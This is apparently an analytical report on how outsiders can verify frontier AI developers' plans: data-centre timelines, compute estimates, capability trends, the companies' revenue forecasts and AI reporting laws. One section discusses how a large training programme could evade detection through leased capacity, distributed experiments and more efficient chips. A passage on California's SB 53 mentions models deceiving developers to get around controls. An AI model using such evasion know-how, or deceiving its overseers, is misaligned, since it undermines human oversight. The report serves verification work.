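Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* first judged from a September 2025 image that the first two buildings were probably running. It now dates the second to December. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational, but five days later Oracle's post implied that only two were. Epoch AI then moved the date for Buildings 3 and 4 from 1 April to late May, and the date for the last two from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. All three errors dated buildings as ready too early. A building can look complete from above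 while technicians inside are still connecting and testing the equipment.

The November date is also an extrapolation, and nobody has observed the last two buildings in operation. In March, Building 8 looked much as Building 3 had in September, so Epoch AI added the seven months Building 3 had taken to start operating. That calculation assumes Building 3 began operating in April, a date since updated to 23 May. With the new date, the same method gives about 21 November for Building 8.

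The companies supplied much of the best evidence about when chips began running. Oracle's statements corrected the April estimate and established the date for Buildings 5 and 6. Images were more useful for checking the companies' claims. For instance, they showed construction equipment around Building 2 when Crusoe called the phase live. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* accepted Crusoe's announcement as accurate and reported a record construction time of 12 months for Abilene. Epoch AI counts 16 months for the first building alone, partly because it starts from land clearing.

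The developer Fermi America states that the initial phase of construction at its Texas campus is complete, but Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* found from satellite images that the company had not started constructing its first buildings.

Whether another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, is behind schedule depends partly on which delivery date is used. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026) gives late 2026 for the whole project. SynMax, a satellite analytics firm, thought 2027 was more realistic for even one building, and the companies involved denied any delay. Epoch AI gives late 2026 for the first building only and expects the full campus at the end of 2028. On Epoch AI's schedule, a mostly empty site in April 2026 is much weaker evidence of delay.

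Outsiders can also attribute construction to the wrong programme. OpenAI considered expanding at Abilene but dropped the plan in March 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, 2026). Crusoe (2026) then announced a 900 MW campus for Microsoft next door. In satellite images, its construction would look very much like OpenAI's expansion going ahead.

### From power to training compute

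To estimate a training run's total computation from a site's power, an outsider has to infer the number of chips, then multiply it by the chips' peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run.

Take a site with 300 MW of total power. If each chip accounts for 1.5 kW, including cooling and everything else, the site holds 200,000 chips. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and sustains 35 per cent of it for 90 days, the run comes to about 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

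| Assumption | Central value | Plausible range | Training compute, × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 200,000 | 143,000 to 280,000 | 3.9 to 7.6 |
| Peak FLOP per second per chip | 10¹⁵ | 0.5 to 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 to 10.9 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 20% to 45% | 3.1 to 7.0 |
| Length of run | 90 days | 60 to 150 days | 3.6 to 9.1 |
| Share of the site used for the run | 100% | 50% to 100% | 2.7 to 5.4 |

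The range for chips comes from the factor of 1.4 in Epoch AI's power estimates. The low end of the range for speed allows for less efficient chips, and the high end allows for faster, less precise arithmetic.

Taking every low value gives 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and taking every high value gives 3.3 × 10²⁷, almost 90 times as much. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, and treating them as independent gives a rough range of 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷. An outsider could therefore say with some confidence that the site can support a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But the estimate is far too imprecise to show whether a developer that planned a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP did only 4 × 10²⁶.

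The share of the site used for training is the hardest assumption to check. Chips produce heat whether they are training a model or answering customers, so the cooling equipment looks the same in both cases. A developer can also change the split from hour to hour, as Anthropic did when it trained in the evenings on chips that served customers by day. Epoch AI notes that outsiders sometimes don't know which company is using a site.

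A fast power meter could help outsiders detect large training runs. In these runs, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so power rises and falls about once a second. Serving a model to users doesn't produce this regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a site-level meter that took at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method identified at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

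At that rate, a site that only served customers would set off about three false alarms a day, so a regulator would need to combine many readings. The test also used no measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger the alarm. Above all, somebody has to install the meter on the site's power supply, because an electricity bill would average the pattern away. This is therefore a tool for regulators with a right of access.

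### What released models show

Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. It times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve much like this one:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the horizon and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and a k of 1, the model would succeed on 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 50 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

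METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so anyone using them as a baseline needs to record which version they used. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours".

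That figure is close to the ceiling of the test. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, including the longest, the data can't show how much further the curve extends. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In later estimates, the horizon doubles about every four months. At that pace, a horizon of 320 minutes in late 2025 would become about 43 hours a year later. With its current tasks, METR couldn't distinguish a model that kept to this trend from one that had fallen well behind it.

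The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has more room to rise because researchers can add harder ones. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, it would have reached about 165, so progress was slightly ahead of trend. But a two-point gap means little, since Epoch AI's own tables differ by 0.4 points on one older model. The best score can also come from any company's released model. To judge whether OpenAI was on plan, an outsider would need to know the score OpenAI had expected.

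Releases lag behind internal work by an unknown and variable amount. OpenAI was already restricting internal work on Astra on 7 August and began releasing it on 3 September, so the gap was at least 27 days. If the index rises by 14 points a year, a one-month delay hides about one point of progress and a six-month delay hides seven. Some models also miss their planned release dates. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Someone watching only releases could have mistaken that for slow research, even though the model already existed.

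### Forecasts as a substitute baseline

Where a developer publishes no plan, an outsider can use a dated forecast instead. The forecast should be specific enough to be proved wrong, and many of the most quoted ones are not. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that such AI arrives this century. The same progress could therefore be ahead of one forecast and behind another. None of these forecasts is about a single firm, and the institute has warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

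Narrower questions are more useful, such as whether a named developer will release its next model by 31 December. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of its probability. If the price implies 70 per cent in June and the date passes with no release, that proves little, because events with a 70 per cent chance fail to happen three times in ten. If the 70 per cent estimates were right and the events were independent, the chance that eight or fewer of 20 such forecasts came true would be only about one in 200. Releases by one developer aren't independent, since a single chip shortage could delay several of them, so the evidence would be weaker than that figure implies. Even a clear pattern of misses wouldn't show whether the developer was late or the traders had been too optimistic.

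For physical capacity, Epoch AI's forecasts are probably the best substitute, because they give a site, an amount and a quarter. They aren't fully independent of the companies, since they're based partly on company announcements and permits. Epoch AI gives the fourth quarter of 2028 for five of the six other American Stargate sites, which suggests that it can't yet tell their timetables apart. Outsiders should keep dated copies of these forecasts too. By November, Epoch AI's page on Abilene showed the same number for projected and current capacity, which would make any site look exactly on plan.

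### Could a large programme stay hidden?

An unacknowledged programme with 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to earlier work cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The building at an entirely new 130 MW site would therefore be hard to hide.

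Outsiders who find a data centre may still not know what it is for. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at about 500 worldwide, and there must be more now. A method that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 500 ordinary sites would produce 25 false leads. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest could be in sites below 100 MW.

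Chip records also leave gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production figures to estimate which countries have the chips. Identifying the chips' owners is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million frontier chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The hypothetical programme would need only 3 per cent of those remaining chips.

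Leased capacity is harder to detect than a new site. If a developer rents 13 MW in each of ten commercial data centres, every building may already be on a public map under its landlord's name, and a change of tenant doesn't alter the exterior. A listed company's accounts might reveal the leases, but those of a private firm or a state probably wouldn't. A single large training run is technically difficult to spread across distant sites, but experiments are easier to spread, and they take up most of the research compute at the developers with published figures. Belfield's 2024 proposals assumed that frontier training needs huge, visible sites, and he conceded that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for his proposals.

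People are a better source in these cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom may talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even if a developer split its compute across fairly small sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds infrared images and energy monitoring, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to plan its inspections.

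Combining weak signals helps most when they are independent. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a company is running a large secret programme at 1 per cent. She then finds unexplained chip purchases, which are five times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't, a new power connection (four times as likely) and a burst of specialist hiring (three times). If the signals are independent, they multiply the odds by 60 and raise the probability to about 38 per cent. But an expanding cloud company would also buy chips, add power and hire specialists. If allowing for that cuts the combined factor to six, the probability is only about 6 per cent. That could justify questions to the company, and perhaps an inspection where the law allows one, but not an accusation.

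Outsiders would therefore probably notice a new undisclosed campus of several hundred megawatts, at least in a country with public permits and a free press. They could easily miss a programme of 100,000 chips in leased buildings, and would be even less likely to notice a known developer moving capacity from customers to training. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get harder as dangerous capabilities require less compute, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. More efficient chips also make detection harder. If performance per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, computing power that takes 130 MW with H100s would take only about 32 MW with chips three years newer.

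## Are the expected benefits arriving as planned?

Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than the company forecast, but the date when it might stop burning cash has slipped. OpenAI has raised its forecasts of both revenue and losses. Businesses that use AI report more activity, but the evidence that their profits have risen is much weaker. Benefits to the public are the hardest to judge, partly because developers rarely state them in a way that anyone could check.

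### What a benefits plan needs

A benefits plan should name the benefit, its value at the start, the date by which that value should change and the person responsible for it. It also needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the programme.

Suppose an insurer pays $500,000 a year for an AI system that helps staff process claims. In January a claim takes 60 minutes, and the head of claims promises 45 minutes by December. In December it takes 48, an apparent saving of 12 minutes. But the time was already falling by three minutes a year, so the system saved only nine. Across 200,000 claims, at $40 an hour, nine minutes per claim are worth $1.2 million, which leaves $700,000 after paying for the system. If the insurer had ignored the earlier trend, it would have claimed $1.1 million. It gains even the $700,000 only if it uses the spare hours to handle more claims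 or employs fewer people.

The plan also has to specify who benefits. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The lost revenue counts against the firm's plan, but it was a saving for customers. Revenue can also come from uses the firm doesn't want. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers. On nine months' revenue, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

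Public benefits are much vaguer. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's legal purpose as developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", a goal with no starting value or date. The prospectus also cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low. The forecast has a quantity and a date, but testing it would require agreement on how large the economy would have been without AI.

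### Anthropic's revenue came early

Anthropic's forecasts have reached the public through the press, usually from unnamed people or confidential documents. Of the reported results, the 2025 revenue figure is the most reliable, because annual accounts in a US share prospectus have to be audited. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the 2026 interim accounts are unaudited. A *run rate*, or annualised revenue, is less reliable still, because the company chooses how to calculate it.

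| Forecast | When reported | Amount | Outcome | Evidence for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue | Mid-2025 | $2 billion, or $4 billion at best | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | October 2025 | $9 billion | About $9 billion | Press reports |
| Run rate, end of 2026 | October 2025 | $20–26 billion | $30 billion by early April | Press reports |
| 2026 revenue | Early 2026 | Up to $18 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months | Unaudited accounts |
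| Run rate, end of July 2026 | About June 2026 | Over $50 billion | $65 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | May 2026 | $559 million | $974 million | Unaudited accounts |

The Information reported the forecasts for 2025, and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives the result. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* relays the October targets from a Reuters report. Anthropic passed the higher 2026 target almost nine months early, judging by the April figure in aicentral's *Race to a Trillion*. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* includes the forecast for July.

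These results are good for Anthropic, but they don't show that it forecasts well. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was already 85 per cent above the highest figure it had projected for the whole year. Such low forecasts helped to cause the shortage of compute described earlier.

Reports also mix up revenue and run rates. According to Fortune, Anthropic told investors in August 2025 that it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026. But The Information reported in early 2026 that the company had just raised its revenue forecast by 20 per cent, to as much as $18 billion, so the earlier forecast must have been about $15 billion. The $26 billion was almost certainly a run rate. The difference is large for a company growing this fast. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was half that.

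It is too early to judge a newer forecast, in which Anthropic expects its run rate to pass $100 billion this year. The forecast appears in 金融界's *Anthropic年化营收预计突破千亿美元，OpenAI预计2030年营收达3500亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the New York Times. The report wrongly presents the rise from July's $65 billion to the forecast $100 billion as two months' growth. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. Two more months at October's percentage growth rate would take it to about $105 billion.

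Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. The blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to stronger competition from OpenAI. If he is right, much of Anthropic's revenue depends on its having a better model than its rivals.

### Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on the measure

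The Daily Upside's *Pre-IPO, Anthropic Shows Up OpenAI with Surprise Profit Projection* reports that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and compute costs of 56 cents per dollar of revenue. Revenue was actually $11.6 billion, and compute cost about 48 cents per dollar. The higher revenue added about $0.7 billion to profit, and the lower compute costs added about $0.6 billion. Profit was only $0.4 billion above forecast. If the forecast and the accounts use the same definitions, other costs must therefore have been about $0.8 billion higher than expected, which the profit figure alone does not show.

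For the third quarter, Anthropic made a vaguer promise. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported in September that Anthropic had told shareholders to expect another profit. The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026) carried the story. The accounts then showed an operating loss of $567 million. But the promise concerned *adjusted* operating income, which leaves out some costs, and on that measure Anthropic was right. Using the excluded costs in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026), the calculation is:

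−$0.57 billion + $1.07 billion (staff pay in shares) + $1.96 billion (non-cash charitable contributions) = $2.46 billion

That is about 15 per cent of revenue, compared with 19 per cent in the second quarter. The charitable charge comes from a programme that matches employees' donations, and there is a reasonable case for excluding it. Pay in shares is harder to exclude, because without it Anthropic would have to offer its staff something else. Adding back only the donations gives a profit of $1.4 billion. The quarter can therefore show a loss of $0.6 billion, a profit of $1.4 billion or a profit of $2.5 billion, so a plan with a profit target needs to specify which measure it uses.

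Training costs make an even bigger difference. Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*, a Bulgarian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says both Anthropic and OpenAI calculate profit with and without them. Leaving them out shows whether existing models earn more than they cost to serve. But if customers leave when a rival releases a better model, a developer has to keep paying for training to keep its revenue.

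One profitable quarter also doesn't show that profits will last. In early 2026, Anthropic moved the year it expected positive cash flow from 2027 to 2028, although it had raised its revenue forecasts. The Information's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow* reported an earlier projection of $17 billion in cash flow for 2028. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on the share sale, now expects annual free cash flow to turn positive only in 2030, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. Goldman forecasts an outflow of $65.7 billion in 2027 and no annual operating profit before 2029.

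Cash flow had looked much better in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion. Much of the later delay seems to result from a larger programme. Anthropic once projected revenue of $55 billion for 2027, and Goldman now expects $136 billion. Investors may prefer the larger business, but they should compare both its revenue and its cash flow with the old plan, and remember that Goldman is helping to sell the shares.

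### OpenAI's forecasts keep growing

OpenAI expected more than $12 billion of revenue in 2025, up from $3.7 billion the year before, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI*. It also expected to finish the year with a run rate of $20 billion. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that it reached that run rate, citing OpenAI's finance chief.

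The Decoder described OpenAI's $20 billion target as more than four times Anthropic's most optimistic revenue forecast for 2025, but this compares a run rate with a year's revenue. OpenAI's run rate was only about 2.2 times Anthropic's. The two companies' revenue also isn't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue and OpenAI doesn't. Hindustan Times reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those partners' marketplaces. Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, so they were at least that much, and subtracting them would cut Anthropic's revenue for the half-year from $16.3 billion to $13.6 billion or less.

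OpenAI forecast revenue of about $36 billion for 2026, according to internal documents reported by the Financial Times. It took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual revenue run rate near $70 billion. If that figure is right and holds through the last quarter, OpenAI will take in $17.5 billion in those three months and should beat its forecast. The figure is uncertain, though, because it would mean the run rate had nearly tripled since April.

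OpenAI's forecasts of both revenue and losses have grown. It once projected revenue of $200 billion in 2030, and now projects $350 billion. For 2028, The Decoder reported an expected loss of $47 billion. Asianet Newsable later gave an operating loss of $74 billion, and aicentral gave $85 billion in April 2026. These reports may use different measures of loss, so the increase is only approximate. Still, the revenue forecasts alone overstate how much OpenAI's prospects have improved. The company also now expects to break even later than 2030, its previous target.

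OpenAI's user growth was also behind plan. The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that OpenAI was aiming for one billion users within about a year. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in April 2026, so if the target meant weekly users, OpenAI missed it by at least three months. The miss matters less for revenue than it seems, because most users pay nothing and cost money to serve. A better target would be the number of paying users, or the revenue per user minus the cost of answering their requests.

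### Customers are doing more, but are they gaining?

Anthropic's customers keep spending more. Its *net revenue retention* was about 900 per cent in September, which means that existing customers were spending about $9 for every $1 they spent a year earlier. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 1,500 to 11,900 in nine months.

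The ninefold increase in companies' spending on AI is evidence that they benefit from it, since few would spend that much more on something they thought useless. But spending is a cost to the customer, not a measure of benefit, and companies may also be experimenting or buying AI because they fear falling behind.

Survey evidence on earnings is less encouraging. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of companies by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent.

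The share of companies reporting higher earnings from AI can stay flat while the benefit grows, because a company whose gain rose from 1 to 5 per cent of earnings would count once in both years. Managers also have to guess what their earnings would have been without AI. Competition could hide a benefit completely. If every insurer halves the cost of handling claims and then cuts its prices by the amount saved, policyholders gain but no insurer reports higher earnings. To find such a benefit, researchers would need to measure prices and quality as well as profits.

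Studies of software development can follow the work more closely, from code changes to releases to downloads. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Suppose a group of developers used to make 100 code changes a month, leading to 10 releases and 10,000 downloads. With the largest estimated effect, they would make 280 changes and 13 releases. If downloads stayed at 10,000, the average number of downloads per release would fall by 23 per cent.

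Part of the explanation is probably that someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it. By the formula used earlier for research automation, coding 2.8 times faster would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding took up about 36 per cent of the time. Developers may also split the same work into more changes. Users have limited time, so an extra app often takes downloads from another.

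Downloads are an imperfect measure of benefit too. A security fix can be valuable without attracting new users, and much business software never appears in a public store. A company that wants to know whether AI helps should therefore measure a result close to its goal, such as fewer failed payments. It should also introduce the tools to some randomly chosen teams first, so that it can compare them with the teams still working without the tools.

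Anthropic's own figures are also weak evidence of AI's benefits. In the third quarter of 2026, its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, a large increase but far less than 45-fold. Even that increase doesn't measure how much AI helped the staff, because revenue also depends on customer demand, prices and the number of chips Anthropic could rent.

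### Who discovered the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things, and new ones can be useful in medicine and industry. A research group in Copenhagen then objected that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the dispute in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

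Both accounts could be true, because "helped" can describe anything from tidying a draft to supplying the crucial idea. To measure Claude's contribution, someone would have to estimate what the Copenhagen scientists would have found without it, and when. If they would have published the same result three months later, Claude saved them three months. If they would have missed an essential part of the system, Claude's contribution could be much larger. Anthropic would also have to show how much Claude could have worked out without the group's findings.

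Dated laboratory notes and records of what the scientists gave Claude would narrow the disagreement. Reviewers could list each claim in the announcement and mark whether the group had already made it. They could also give the same model only the material that was public beforehand and see whether it reached the same result.

Even with perfect records, there might be no single way to divide credit for the discovery. If it needed both the group's four years of work and Claude's analysis, each side could truthfully claim that it wouldn't have happened without their contribution. Crediting each side with the whole discovery would give a total of 200 per cent. A developer that counts every such case as a benefit of its programme will overstate the total benefit, especially if the universities involved count the same discoveries.

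The public hasn't benefited much yet. Knowing about an enzyme system is valuable to scientists, but patients benefit only if someone turns that knowledge into a treatment that works better than existing ones. A benefits plan for AI in science should therefore track how each discovery is later used, as well as the number of announcements.

### Do benefits always arrive late?

Many economists would find the weak results for customers unsurprising. They see AI as a *general-purpose technology*, one that can change work across most of the economy, and argue that the benefits of such technologies always lag behind the investment.

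Electricity is the standard example of a technology whose benefits arrived late. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories gained little from electric motors for decades after the first power stations opened in the 1880s. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, once each machine had its own motor and factories could be laid out around the flow of work. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson gave an accounting reason why gains can also appear late in the data. Companies spend heavily on retraining and reorganising, but official statistics mostly do not count this as investment, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later.

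The argument is plausible for AI. The developers in the coding study write far more code, but their reviews, testing and customers haven't changed at the same speed, much as early electrified factories kept their drive belts. However, the historical examples are selective. Economists call something a general-purpose technology after it has transformed the economy, so the list leaves out expensive technologies that never did.

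People can also use this argument to explain away any result, because if profits don't rise, they can say the benefits are still on their way. Anyone who relies on it should state in advance how long the lag will be and what should happen first. For example, if reorganisation is the obstacle, companies that scaled up agents in 2025 should pull ahead of similar companies that waited, and those that redesigned their work should pull ahead most. If the early adopters had no better costs, quality or output per worker than the others by the end of 2028, that would count strongly against a lag of about three years. If they still had no advantage in 2032, it would be more reasonable to conclude that the tools had little to offer those companies.

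Comparing early and late adopters would be better than repeating a survey of the whole economy, but it could still mislead. Well-run companies may adopt AI first and would have done better anyway, so researchers would need to compare companies that were growing at similar rates beforehand. The test should also include costs and quality, because profits would not show a benefit that competition passes on to consumers.

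Customers' spending may show sooner whether the expected benefits are arriving. Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue now comes from customers who expect AI to be worth the price, and some of them are paying before they can measure a gain. If customers cut their use while prices stayed constant, without moving to a rival or a cheaper model, that would suggest they had found too little benefit.

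A long lag would hurt investors even if the economists are right. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $100 billion of profit that arrives ten years late is worth about $39 billion. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, long before a lag like electricity's would end, so it needs its customers to keep paying in the meantime.

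## What must developers report, and who checks it?

Most published figures on frontier AI programmes come from documents that developers chose to release or had to file in order to sell shares. AI laws now require some reporting, but mostly on how developers manage catastrophic risks. They rarely require a budget, training schedule or forecast that an official could later compare with the result. A US rule proposed in 2024 came closest to requiring these, but it never took effect.

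### The American rule about plans

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or planning to develop, the largest AI models. Companies had to report their "ongoing or planned activities" in training, their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered very large computing clusters.

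The department proposed a permanent version in September 2024. It would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above a set size, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. Officials would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

A developer planning to start such a run in May 2025 would have declared it in January. If the run still hadn't begun by July, the developer's next reports would have shown the delay, and officials could have asked why. The January report would have served as a baseline, with a date and a copy outside the developer's control. The duty applied whether or not the developer meant to release the model, so it would have covered systems that only the developer's staff used.

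The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey and direct industry for national defence. Wilful refusal to report carried at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

### Laws in Europe and the states

The table compares the dead proposal with the main laws that have replaced it.

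| Rule | What the developer reports | Before or after | To whom | How often | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Large training runs and clusters | Before | Commerce Department | Quarterly | $10,000 and a year in prison |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, their risks, serious incidents | Before release; incidents after | The EU's AI Office | For each model, with updates | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
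| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, new models, risks of internal use, incidents | Models at release; incidents after | The public and the state's emergency office | Internal-use summaries every three months by default | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework, new models, incidents | Models at release; incidents after | The public and a new state office | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

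The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve compute in advance, so this notice can arrive before training starts. But the Commission learns little from it beyond the fact that a frontier developer is training another frontier model, which it could already have expected. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, and the largest runs of 2025 probably used ten times that much compute. The developer doesn't have to give a finishing date or a budget.

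The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires more. It is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, and companies that sign its safety chapter must give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model before release. The framework must say when the company expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built. This estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The requirement to forecast is the most useful provision in force for monitoring plans. If a company forecasts that it will reach a tier between January and June 2027 and gets there in October 2026, the AI Office can see that progress was faster than the forecast on which the company based its precautions.

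California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and the reason within 30 days, which gives some legal force to the kind of version record that Anthropic keeps voluntarily. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

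New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also adopted a frontier safety law, SB 315. The office of one of the federal bill's sponsors says the bill would move all three states' frontier rules to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

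These laws cover internal use unevenly. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This duty is valuable because it applies before a model is released, but officials receive only a summary, and only of the assessments the developer made. European law is less clear. The AI Act mainly regulates models placed on the market. Its preamble describes an exception for purely internal use but adds that models posing systemic risks should always meet the relevant obligations. A developer could use a new model for research for months while lawyers disputed whether the obligations applied.

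None of these laws requires developers to report how much of their research AI does. The EU Code tells companies to consider whether a model could automate AI research, which concerns the model's abilities rather than how the company works. Pistillo and colleagues point out that reports on models at release leave out how a company organises its research and how much of that research agents do. They also note that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels, similar to the figures Anthropic has published voluntarily.

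The fines vary enormously. Anthropic spent about $108 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 13 minutes of that spending. A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year would be about $1 billion. The Californian fine would do little to deter a company that expected to lose a month's lead by reporting honestly.

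Another weakness of laws that make developers follow their own frameworks is that the developer writes the framework. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic for creating a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. thezvi lists this complaint among others in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, the state can enforce only the looser of the company's two policies, and the company follows the stricter one voluntarily. California requires a framework to address the risks of internal use but lets the developer decide how.

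### The bills before Congress

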